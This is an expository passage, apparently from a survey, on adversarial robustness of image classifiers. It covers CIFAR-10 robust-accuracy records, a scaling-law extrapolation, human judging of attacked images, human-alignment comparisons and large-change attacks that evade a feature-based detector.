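In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a large network on 500 million mostly synthetic images. At the standard CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, it reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. That is the highest robust accuracy for this budget in Croce and colleagues' RobustBench table, and the next highest is 73.10%. On ImageNet at 4/255, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies of 26% to 64%.

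To estimate how far more computing power could raise the CIFAR-10 record, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss to networks of different sizes:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. (The full version also accounts for the quality of the synthetic images.) The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but $E$ remains. Converted to accuracy, the formula predicts a plateau near 90%. Reaching human performance would take around $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. That is an extrapolation by many orders of magnitude from experiments on a single family of networks.

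They then looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. The people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on these images than on the unaltered originals. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those (about 280), most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

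For those 280 or so images, the network had changed its answer along with the true label. The benchmark counts these correct answers as errors, but the images are neither sensitivity-based nor invariance-based examples. To score 100% on the benchmark, a network would have to keep the old label on all of them, which would make them invariance-based examples. So even a budget of 8/255 seems too large for about 3% of CIFAR-10's test images. Most of the other invalid images showed nothing clear, so they have no right answer.

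AutoAttack searches only for changed predictions, so this study couldn't find invariance-based examples among the 7,371 images on which the network withstood the attack. A search like the one on MNIST might find many or few, and the 3% can't be used to estimate their number.

The judging was also informal. Only three people, all from the research team, judged the images, and CIFAR-10's tiny photographs are hard to make out. The network got about 630 images wrong even without an attack, so some of the invalid ones may have been unclear from the start. Without the invalid images, the record would be $7{,}371/9{,}273 = 79.49\%$. That figure is slightly generous, because an image that one attack can turn into another class may also have perturbations that fool the network without changing the class. Testing such images with a smaller perturbation budget would still check for these.

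Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would correctly label 90.46% of all the attacked images, close to the predicted plateau. They assume that people would get every image right that the network did. The estimate also doesn't measure how people would do on images designed to fool them instead of the network.

### Newer comparisons with people

The most thorough recent comparison, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), uses images that are not limited by a perturbation budget. The researchers searched a generative model for images on which two of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. One network might classify an image as a lion and the other as a container ship. They made 1,008 such images, and 60 people chose between the two classes, with ten judgements per image.

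Each network agreed with individual people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images designed to make it disagree with another network. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' agreement with people remained near 50% even on images for which all ten people gave the same answer.

The average over the four networks has to be 50%, because two networks assign different classes to each image and exactly one of them agrees with whichever class a person chooses. The informative result is that none of the four did clearly better than the others, as a network with human-like boundaries would have.

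Results are easier to interpret for networks that weren't used to make the images. Seventeen other robust networks from RobustBench agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these networks, those with higher robust accuracy didn't tend to agree more with people. Reznik and colleagues stress that the networks didn't fail at what they were trained to do, since adversarial training constrains predictions only near natural images and the images in this experiment didn't have to be near natural ones. The experiment included no undefended networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training brought the networks closer to people or took them further away.

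Other work suggests that adversarial training brings networks closer to human perception in some respects. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated images that a network treats as equivalent, and found that people recognised those from a robust network better than those from a standard one. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that robust networks make it harder to find two images of different classes with nearly the same class scores. This doesn't contradict their digit study, which concerned the final label and changes within a budget. Adversarial training may make a network's internal responses more human-like overall while making its answers too rigid near the training images.

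### Large changes that leave the prediction alone

Some attacks keep the prediction constant while changing the image as much as possible. Researchers sometimes call these "Type I" attacks, after the statistical term for a false positive. The name is unrelated to tilt type 1.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, reverse the usual constraint and require a change of at least some large size $\delta$:

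$$\|x' - x\| \ge \delta \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') = f(x) = y.$$

Their attack repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the loss for the original label until the image has changed enough. With changes of 80 brightness levels out of 255, the targeted ImageNet network kept the original label on about 65% to 91% of images across four versions of the attack. Other networks recognised fewer than 5% of the altered images. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) points out that the idea dates back to at least 2022, when Borji published essentially the same formulation.

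The altered images mostly look like coloured noise, and people can't put them in any class. They therefore have more in common with fooling images and don't meet Tramèr and colleagues' definition of invariance-based examples.

| Kind | Size of change | Prediction | What people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-based | Within the budget | Changes | The original class |
| Invariance-based | Within the budget | Stays | A different class |
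| Invariance-based, 2018 definition | Any | Stays | A different class |
| "New type" of 2025 | Above a minimum | Stays | Often nothing recognisable |

Borji tested the last entry with a pilot study of five people on CIFAR-10. They recognised 88% of the images after an $L_2$ change of 2.5, 37% after a change of 8 and 8% after a change of 16. The network kept the right label throughout, with nearly full confidence. Random noise of the same size made the images about as hard for people to recognise, so the attack differs from random noise in its effect on the network.

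CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, accepts meaningless images, as ordinary classifiers do. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 for a vague caption. Starting from noise, Salvatore and colleagues found images that scored at least 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom", and these images varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions. A caption of random letters gave nearly the same result.

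Adversarial training gave no protection against Borji's attack. A network with 45% robust accuracy against PGD did not change its prediction for any of the heavily altered images, and across the defences tested on CIFAR-10, robustness to small changes was almost uncorrelated with resistance to large ones. A detector that compares the network's internal features with those of normal images caught all the altered images at first. When the attacker added a small penalty for images the detector would score as unusual, the detector caught none, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.
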